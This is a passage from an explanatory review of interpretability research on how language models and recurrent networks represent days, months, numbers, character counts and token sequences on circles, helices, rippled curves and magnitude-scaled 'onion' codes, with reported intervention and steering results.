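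The team replaced the day or month in each question with every other possible one, which made 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They compared each model's scores for the original answer and the new one. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from the other question, especially for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

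A circle found by fitting a probe to the questions might be specific to them, so Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in layer 8 of Mistral with the plane that the SAE search had found in ordinary text. The new answer then scored 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 higher with the fitted probe. In other layers, the SAE plane worked better than the probe. In layer 6, the new answer scored 2.32 higher with the SAE plane, while the probe fitted to layer 8 had no such effect. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

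These experiments show that later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question, but not that the model computes the answer by rotating around the circle. A model that converted the day into a number and then added the numbers would respond to the interventions in the same way.

### Addition in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B converts months into numbers. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

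Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for a small subspace that they could swap between two questions to change the month in the model's calculation. At the last token, the swap worked in over 95% of cases just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer worked instead. The model therefore combines the month and the interval in this MLP. Using probes, they found a circle of months at the token that names the month, but none for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

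They also took the result of a month question from the middle of the network and inserted it into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month. Results of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, which is hard to reconcile with rotation because both stand for March and are therefore the same point on a circle of twelve months. The reverse transfer also worked. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question could make the model answer "February".

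Some wrong answers also fit this account. For intervals longer than a year, the model often computed the right sum (30 for twenty months after October) but didn't convert it to the right month.

In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons (about 0.2%) do most of the addition. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons write to circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, like the circles that make up the helices models use for ordinary addition. Llama 3.1 8B therefore still uses angles to add, but on circles for numbers instead of months.

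The two sets of experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the day or month before the model did the addition, so the later layers would have converted the new day or month into a number. These interventions changed the answers, so the objection that models don't use their circles is too strong. There is little evidence that models answer the questions by rotating the circle of days or months, and there is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. Mistral 7B, which gave some of the clearest intervention results, might still work differently. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward.

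### Distances around the circle

Even if a model doesn't rotate the circle, distances along it could still be meaningful. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. They assume that each value has its own direction, that nearby values have nearby directions, and that over short distances the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance between their values. They prove that, under these assumptions, the length of any path along the manifold formed by the directions is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values.

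On a circle of weekdays with radius 1, for example, the straight line from Monday to Tuesday has length 0.87 and the one from Monday to Thursday has length 1.95. The second line is only 2.2 times as long as the first, although Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, both in days and along the circle.

This can hold even if the manifold isn't a perfect circle. In Mistral 7B, Modell and colleagues found that the loops of weekdays and months bend through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the faster waves would cause such bends.

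Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances between activations with distances between outputs. In layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because the model gives some probability to the neighbours of the right answer. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. With straight-line distances between the activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

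Steering the activation along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Steering in a straight line cut across the inside of the loop and made the answer jump between non-adjacent days. This is causal evidence that the order around the loop matters for the output, but it comes from a layer close to the end of the network, where the loop represents the answer rather than the day in the question.

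### Seven days or a continuous ring

The smooth curve passes through points between the days, and it isn't obvious that these points mean anything. The theorem about distances requires paths through intermediate values, which a set of seven weekdays doesn't have. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points between days represent time. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday".

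Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal size in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model stores the time of day mostly outside that plane.

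Points between two days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is, as points on the edge of a belief simplex do. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre but stayed in the direction of one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. By comparison, an even mixture of Monday and Thursday would lie midway between their points, 78% closer to the centre. For these sentences, the activation's angle represents the day and its radius represents how certain the day is.

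The days also behave like separate states when researchers steer between them early in the network. Steering around the circle in layer 2 changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. Only steering near the output produced the smooth changes reported by Wurgaft and colleagues. In a map of how strongly small changes in layer 2 affect layer 28, each day lay in a region of low sensitivity that extended outwards from the centre like a spoke.

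Gupta and colleagues are cautious about this map because low sensitivity may not mark the activations a model normally produces. The output tokens for the seven days also cause part of the pattern, though a weaker version remained without them.

Excerpts from ordinary web pages provide more direct evidence. In these, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Much of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same way. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The context thus mostly adds its own vector to the day's vector, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, and leaves the gaps between the days largely empty.

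Finer divisions of time may fill such gaps. Modell and colleagues gave an OpenAI text-embedding model every date from 1 January to 31 December, and the embeddings formed a rough loop through the year. Nobody has yet repeated the tests for separate states on that loop, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to future work.

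## Helices and rippled curves for numbers and counts

A closed loop suits weekdays and months because they repeat. Language models also use curves to represent quantities that don't repeat. The two best-studied cases are a helix for the numbers in a sum and a rippled curve for the count of characters in a line of text. In both, researchers have traced how later layers use the curve.

### Numbers on a helix

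In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) had GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They then ran GPT-J on single numbers and examined the activations after its first layer. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component rose in almost a straight line. They also found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 using Fourier analysis, which splits a sequence into waves. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

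Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula for the activation of a number a:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

Each column of the matrix C is a direction in activation space, and B(a) lists how far to go along each one. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, in which the cosine and sine terms trace a circle while the term a moves steadily along the axis. The fitted version has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so four circles share one axis and B(a) has nine entries. The sine entry for period 2 is always zero, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a. The "circle" with period 2 is therefore a single direction, with even numbers at one end and odd numbers at the other.

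### Adding on several circles at once

To add two numbers on a circle, a network has to add their angles, as in the clock algorithm for weekdays. For 27 + 35, the angles are as follows:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Combined angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
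| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | It is 62, if the angle is exact |

The circle with period 100 could in principle identify the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so with an error of up to 10° the answer could be anything from 60 to 64. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart, so the same error still leaves the last digit clearly as 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests the same reason for the smaller circles, but calls it an open question.

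Adding the activations for 27 and 35 gives the right linear term, since 27 + 35 = 62, but the wrong angles on the circles. On the circle with period 10, the sum of the two vectors points to 216°, midway between their angles, which would mean a last digit of 6. Computing the correct angle, 72° for a last digit of 2, takes the same products of sines and cosines as rotating a weekday.

In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this computation through the layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' total effect. The model still completed 80% of the prompts with all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values.

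They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a combination of waves in a, b and a + b. Running GPT-J with these fitted inputs kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. However, they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, so the evidence shows what goes into the middle MLPs and what comes out, but not exactly how those layers do the calculation.

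A model could add two numbers on a straight line without computing any products, which would seem simpler than using a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number activations. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on it gave the correct answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, because even tiny errors matter when a line has to hold a hundred numbers. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these sums right.

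GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only on the largest circle and in the linear term. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so failure to carry a digit doesn't explain these errors. *The Shape of Addition*, which studies sums of more than two numbers, attributes errors to noise that pushes an activation into the region for a wrong digit.

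### Replacing activations with the helix

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum such as a′ + b and replaced its activation at the first number with the helix formula's prediction for a different number, a. If the formula captures what the model uses, the model's score for the answer a + b should rise.

They compared the helix with the real activation for a and with three simplified versions of it. One kept only the first nine principal components. Another used the circles without the linear term, and the third was a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest rise in the score at any layer of GPT-J:

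| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

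For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the same number of principal components, and the circles provided most of the effect. It did worse for division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

A formula with nine functions might fit many patterns, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted it to numbers in a random order. The resulting helix had no useful effect on the answers. The helix fitted to correctly ordered numbers still did better than the principal components when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%. Removing its dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

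### The addition module in Llama

The evidence for the clock algorithm was weakest in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b accounted for less of the activation's effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that Llama's gated MLPs were responsible. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two values computed from the input, so it might be able to form products of sines and cosines more directly.

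Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 neurons that do most of this model's addition fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. When they moved results from month questions into ordinary sums, some answers were exactly 100 too high. This is consistent with numbers being represented on circles. The periods they found, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

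They tested the circles directly by fitting probes to ordinary sums, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the result at each period. They then used these probes to set the circles to different angles while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?", setting the circles to the angles for 6 instead of the correct sum, 7, should change the answer from July to June. These changes generally moved the answer to the intended month, day or hour, even though the researchers had fitted the probes only to ordinary sums.

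The steering worked with circles enlarged to ten times their natural radius. Feucht and colleagues take the need for such large changes as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the later computation. Goodfire, where the study was done, says in its article for a general audience that the steering proves the circles are "real computational objects" and not artefacts of visualisation. In a footnote, it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because the circles had to be enlarged.

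The evidence supports the footnote better. Activations with circles ten times their natural size are unlike any the model normally produces, so the result shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so alone at their natural strength. Swapping results between month questions and sums is better evidence that Llama represents the result as a number, because the swaps used natural activations. But they would work equally well if the number's representation had some other shape.

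### Counting characters in a line

Sums are an artificial test, since researchers choose the numbers and the model has to answer with one. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model needs but never has to write down, the number of characters so far in the current line. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have line breaks that keep each line within a fixed width, and a language model can't predict the breaks without this count. It receives only tokens, which vary in length and don't come with a character count.

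The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line before "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues also wrapped a large collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability.

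When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation between them. A linear probe predicted the count from the activations after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but this high R² does not prove that the count lies along one direction.

Sparse dictionary features gave another description of the same curve. Ten features were active over overlapping ranges of counts, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the counts grew. Together, the ten features closely reconstructed the curve.

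To test whether the model uses this six-dimensional subspace, the researchers removed it from the activations. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They also edited the activation at the end of the "aluminum" text by subtracting the average for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count. This edit, made within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

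### Why the curve ripples

If a model stored a count as a distance along one straight direction, with equal steps between counts, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale their activations, which removes differences in length between vectors that point the same way. At the other extreme, giving each count from 1 to 150 its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, and mistaking 42 for 43 would be as serious as mistaking it for 142.

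A curve in a few dimensions avoids both problems. As a simplified example, if the 150 counts are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2.4° apart and the distance between them is 0.042. We can add two more circles in four further dimensions, with the counts going round one twice and the other three times. If we then shrink all three circles so that each vector still has length 1, the distance between neighbours more than doubles, to 0.090. This makes neighbouring counts easier for the model to tell apart without making its vectors longer.

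The faster circles also make the curve ripple. With one circle, the cosine between two counts falls steadily until they are on opposite sides of the circle. With three circles, it falls to −0.44 at a distance of 31 counts, rises to about 0.02 at 53, and falls again to −0.33 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it in the activation averages, the probes and the dictionary features. It is a form of interference, in which representing many counts in a few dimensions makes some distant counts more similar than they would otherwise be.

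They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. This supports the idea that ripples can arise whenever many ordered points have to stay close to their neighbours and far from all other points in limited space, but it doesn't show that training applies the same forces.

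### Comparing two counts by rotation

To detect that a line is about to end, the model has to compare the current count with the line width, which it infers from earlier lines. It represents the width on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. Some attention heads then compare the two curves. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix and earlier activations by another, and the dot products of the results determine which earlier tokens it attends to.

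Suppose the character count and the line width both lie on circles with 2.4° per character. A count of 42 is at 100.8° and a width of 50 is at 120°. If a head rotates the count by 19.2°, the two line up and their dot product is at its largest. The same rotation matches a count of 92 with a width of 100, so the head detects that eight characters remain whatever the width is. A one-dimensional code wouldn't allow this, because the dot product would be the count times the width. That gives 2,100 for 42 characters in a line of 50 and 6,000 for 60 characters in a line of 100, although the second line has 40 characters left.

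Faster waves make the match more precise. If 20 characters remain instead of eight, the dot product is still 0.88 on a single circle but falls to 0.49 with the three circles from the earlier example.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work in this way. Before the head's matrices were applied, the cosine between the probe vectors for counts and widths was at most about 0.25, and it was highest when the two values were equal. After the matrices were applied, the highest cosines were almost 1 and occurred where the width was slightly larger than the count. A random head from the same layer produced almost no such structure.

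A single attention head leaves some distances ambiguous. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads in the same layer had different offsets, and together their outputs distinguished the two. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages ranked a position before a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

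Gurnee and colleagues also used this account to find a way to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in records of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. When "@@" was inserted into the "aluminum" text, the heads attended to it rather than only to the earlier line breaks, and the model stopped predicting the break correctly. Of 180 two-character insertions tested, most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly from code, disrupted the prediction badly. The insertions that drew the most attention away from the earlier line breaks tended to disrupt it most.

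Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because its weights aren't public, but Gurnee and colleagues published traces of the same task in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Steering along a curve

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, a straight path between two values leaves the curve and passes through activations that the model rarely or never produces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* illustrates this with a small network trained on mountain car, a simple video game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The network predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action, such as accelerating left or right.

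The network's image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. As the car moves through the valley, these activations trace a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation in 20 steps from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal, both along a fitted curve and along a straight line. Along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurred or its position became uncertain, and then it jumped to its destination. Goodfire says that some straight paths also crossed the curve at an unrelated point, which made the car jump to the position represented there.

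Such crossings are possible because the curve folds back towards itself. The car's positions at the left wall and near the goal are far apart in the valley but have similar activations. Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The outputs in this comparison are probabilities for the car's positions, calculated from how close the activation is to the average activation for each position. This calculation partly guarantees a good match with the activations, so the predicted frames are better evidence.

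In Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs are the model's next-token probabilities. Besides weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues tested letters ("What letter comes four letters after M?") and ages, which form open curves instead of loops. At each point of a path, they measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's normal answers, then summed these distances. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow that curve, and compared the resulting path with the curve through the activations.

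| Task | Deviation on curved path | Deviation on straight path | R² of path found from outputs | R² of straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, straight paths deviated 2.8 times as much. In the weekday example from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path even made the model predict tokens that weren't days of the week.

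The backward search is the more independent test because it targets only the outputs and could have found a different path. The forward comparison favours the curve because the curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate answer. A path from Monday to Thursday through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those days in order, even if it consists of straight segments. The comparison is therefore better evidence for passing through the right activations in the right order than for any particular smooth curve between them. The evidence that weekdays form separate clusters also supports this interpretation.

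Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a shape that can't come from the training data. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk over it. The activations formed a curved sheet, and moving across the sheet in one direction changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid with little effect on the other. Straight paths again made the predicted position jump between distant points.

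In all of these tasks, the quantity has a known order, which the researchers used to fit the curves, and the answer names the quantity directly. Wurgaft and colleagues note that refusal, flattery and other abstract behaviours may not have such a clear shape, and that their tests cover only the next token. The results don't yet show that following curves improves the kinds of steering people want in practice.

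Goodfire has a commercial interest in such methods. Ho (2024), in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, invited readers to try the company's steering technology on its platform. The company has published code for the steering and addition studies, so others can check the results on Llama, whose weights are public.

### The objection from PCA

Many of these curves first appeared in PCA plots, and PCA turns almost any gradually changing sequence into waves. Suppose a model represented the counts from 1 to 150 by taking one step for each count, always of the same length and always in a new perpendicular direction. This path never turns back and has no period. Yet after centring, its principal components are exactly cosine waves, and component k has the value

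cos(πk(n − ½)/150)

at count n, up to a constant factor. The first component is half a wave, the second a full wave and the third one and a half waves. Plotting the first two against each other gives an arch, and adding the third gives a twisting curve. The first six contain 91% of the variation.

The twisting curve in Haiku, with 95% of its variation in six components, is therefore weak evidence of any special shape. Gurnee and colleagues give the general reason for points on a loop in their appendix, and it is the same as for the circle of months. They report that waves explain at most 10% less of the variation in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, but if the objection is right, we should expect a close match here too.

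Ringing is harder to explain this way. In the path with perpendicular steps, the dot product between the vectors for two counts, measured from the average, falls steadily as the counts move apart, and stays negative once it becomes negative. In Haiku, the average activations for two counts become similar again at larger distances. The researchers found this by comparing the vectors directly, without a plot.

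The attention heads provide separate evidence. Gurnee and colleagues took separately trained probes for counts and widths and passed them through the model's own weights. They found a head that matches each count with a slightly larger width, across a whole range of widths, and PCA would not cause this. They also point out that a linear map can slide a curve made of waves along itself in this way, but can't do so with an arbitrary smooth curve.

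For the number helix, the objection applies mainly to the slowest wave, which has a period of 100. A gradual sequence puts most of its variation into slow waves. In a path of perpendicular steps through 100 numbers, for example, the component with period 10 would have less than 0.2% of the variation. Strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 therefore mean that 7 resembles 17 more than smoothness can explain. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they were cautious about slow waves and chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. In one test, they fitted that wave without the numbers ending in 3, and the missing numbers landed roughly where they belonged, but almost any smooth sequence would give the same result.

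One weakness of their Fourier analysis is that the wave with period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They keep this wave because it improves the interventions and because many neurons respond to it.

The interventions are the best answer to the objection because they measure the model's output rather than the shape of a plot. The polynomial in Kantamneni and Tegmark's comparison can also follow a smooth curve, but it had less than half the helix's effect on addition. In Haiku, changing the count in six dimensions changed where the model broke lines. That experiment replaces one count with another and leaves the ripples in place, so it confirms that the model uses the count's position but doesn't test whether the ripples are necessary.

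## Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

The helices and rippled curves each lie in a fixed subspace, so researchers can change a number or a count by editing the activation there. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that can't be edited this way, found in recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of tokens. The smallest of these networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence but a different magnitude for each. The paper calls this an onion representation because the network recovers the sequence one layer at a time, starting with the layer of largest magnitude.

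### The repeat task

The network receives one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols, and then a marker that signals it to repeat them in order. As it repeats them, each token it produces becomes its next input.

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a single state vector h from one token to the next. By the time the marker arrives, this vector has to hold the whole sequence. The update at step t is

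hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here the network computes uₜ, a candidate for the new state, from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gate zₜ has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A value near 0 keeps the old state, and a value near 1 replaces it with uₜ.

Csordás's team trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 dimensions. The 48-dimensional networks repeated 95% of new sequences without an error, the 64-dimensional ones 97%, and the larger ones practically all.

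### Reading the layers in order

Suppose there are only two symbols, with the vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and that the network stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. The sequence AB then gives the state 1·A + 0.1·B = (1, 0.1). The first coordinate is larger, so the output layer picks A. The network receives A as its next input and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0, 0.1). Now the second coordinate is larger, so the output is B. The same procedure works for all four sequences:

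| Sequence | State | First output | State after subtraction | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A | (0.1, 0) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | A | (0, 0.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | B | (0.1, 0) | A |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B | (0, 0.1) | B |

A GRU can produce such scales by gradually closing its gates. If the gate is 0.5 for the first token and 0.05 for the second, the first token enters with weight 0.5 and keeps 95% of it at the next step, which leaves 0.475. The second enters with weight 0.05, so the first is 9.5 times as strong. In a network with 64 dimensions, Csordás and colleagues saw the gates close gradually and together.

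They also built a toy model in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Even if all the later tokens are the same symbol, their scales add up to less than 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 0.67, so they can't outweigh the first token's scale of 1. This works for any ratio below one half. They trained only the token vectors and the output layer, and all five versions of the model repeated the test sequences perfectly. The ninth token has a scale of only about 0.0007, so numerical precision limits how long a sequence can be. The GRUs still learned such codes with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many coordinates store the same information.

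### Why no subspace holds one position

In the two-token example, no linear readout can isolate the second token. Changing the first token from A to B changes the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second changes it by the parallel vector (−0.1, 0.1). A linear readout that ignores the first token must give zero for (−1, 1), so it also gives zero for (−0.1, 0.1) and ignores the second token.

A linear readout with a threshold can't recover the second token either. The four states lie on a straight line in the order AA, AB, BA, BB. One cut in the middle separates the sequences that start with A from those that start with B, but the second token alternates along the line, so no single cut can separate its two values.

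Someone who knows the current second token can still change it easily. Adding (−0.1, 0.1) turns AA into AB and BA into BB.

### Testing three hypotheses

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for some positions from the state for one sequence into the state for another. They counted the edit as successful only if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

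Their next hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. A network that receives its own output could find the pair that starts with the token it has just produced, then produce the second token in that pair. This is ambiguous when a token occurs twice, so the network would need an additional mechanism for those sequences.

Neither hypothesis explained the smallest networks. After seeing their gates close gradually, the team tried an edit based on magnitudes:

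h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

The vectors e_old and e_new represent the old and new tokens, and sⱼ is the scale for position j. The team learned the token vectors and the four scaling vectors g, γ, β and b while leaving the network itself unchanged. The table gives the percentage of successful edits:

| Dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Magnitudes |
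|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced the success rate of the magnitude edit to 21%.

The magnitude edit also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone is not evidence of an onion. The formula gives each coordinate its own decay rate, so the edit can change direction with position and roughly imitate a linear code. The case for onions in the small networks also depends on the failure of the linear edits.

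The search method could have caused that failure, so the team trained more networks without feeding their output back into them. With 64 dimensions, these networks repeated almost every sequence. Edits based on pairs succeeded 95% of the time and edits based on magnitudes only 41%, so the search can find linear subspaces in a network of this size.

Probes gave a similar result. The table shows how often each kind of probe recovered the sequence from the final state of a 64-dimensional network:

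| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 1% | 89% |
| Small nonlinear network (MLP) | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| Repeated subtraction of the largest layer | 97% | 96% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |

The first column shows that the sequence is present in the state but hard to extract all at once. The probes that recover it almost every time remove each token from the state before decoding the next.

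### Why larger networks use linear codes

A code with one direction for each symbol at each position needs 30 · 9 = 270 directions, while an onion needs only 30 directions at nine scales. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks tend to use separate subspaces when they have enough dimensions. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates of different coordinates closed sharply at different times. A coordinate keeps its value once its gate closes, so different groups of coordinates store different positions.

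A shortage of dimensions can't fully explain why networks learn onion codes. The 64-dimensional networks without feedback had no more dimensions available, yet they learned a linear code and solved the task. A linear code can fit its 270 directions into 64 dimensions because they don't have to be perpendicular and at most nine are active at once. Feedback also matters because the network uses it to determine which layer to subtract. The experiments suggest that networks learn an onion code when feedback lets them use it and they have few enough dimensions to benefit from it.

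### Compared with simplices and circles

Researchers can edit the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, and an affine map recovers the beliefs in a simplex. The onion code has no such plane or map for the token at a given position, so it's a stronger counterexample to the claim that all features are directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the same distinction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where they call the onion code "patently non-linear" but describe the circles as linear features with several dimensions. Geiger also co-wrote the GRU study.

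The onion violates Olah's scaling condition, because shrinking a token's vector to a tenth of its length moves the token to another position instead of making it weaker. It still meets the addition condition, since the state is a sum of one vector per position and the successful edits work by adding a vector. Olah's warning about having to start over, which Csordás and colleagues quote, therefore only partly applies.

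As with OthelloGPT, whether the representation is linear depends on the choice of feature. In the two-token example, the second coordinate gives the total strength of B, which is a linear feature. With a third position at scale 0.01, a total of 1.01 would mean that B occurs first and third. However, the network has to produce the token at each position, which is not a linear feature.

Claims about nonlinear codes also need limits on the method used to find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights. The edits to the GRUs are much less flexible because they use one vector per token and a single formula for all positions. They also failed more often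 than not in networks of the same size trained without feedback, so they can't make every network appear to use an onion code.

### Transformers and modern recurrent models

Only the smallest networks relied on onions, and the task was to repeat random tokens in order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that an onion can't give access to positions in arbitrary order, and that it may not be useful for more realistic tasks. They also argue that large language models could still use such codes despite their size, because these models track an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream.

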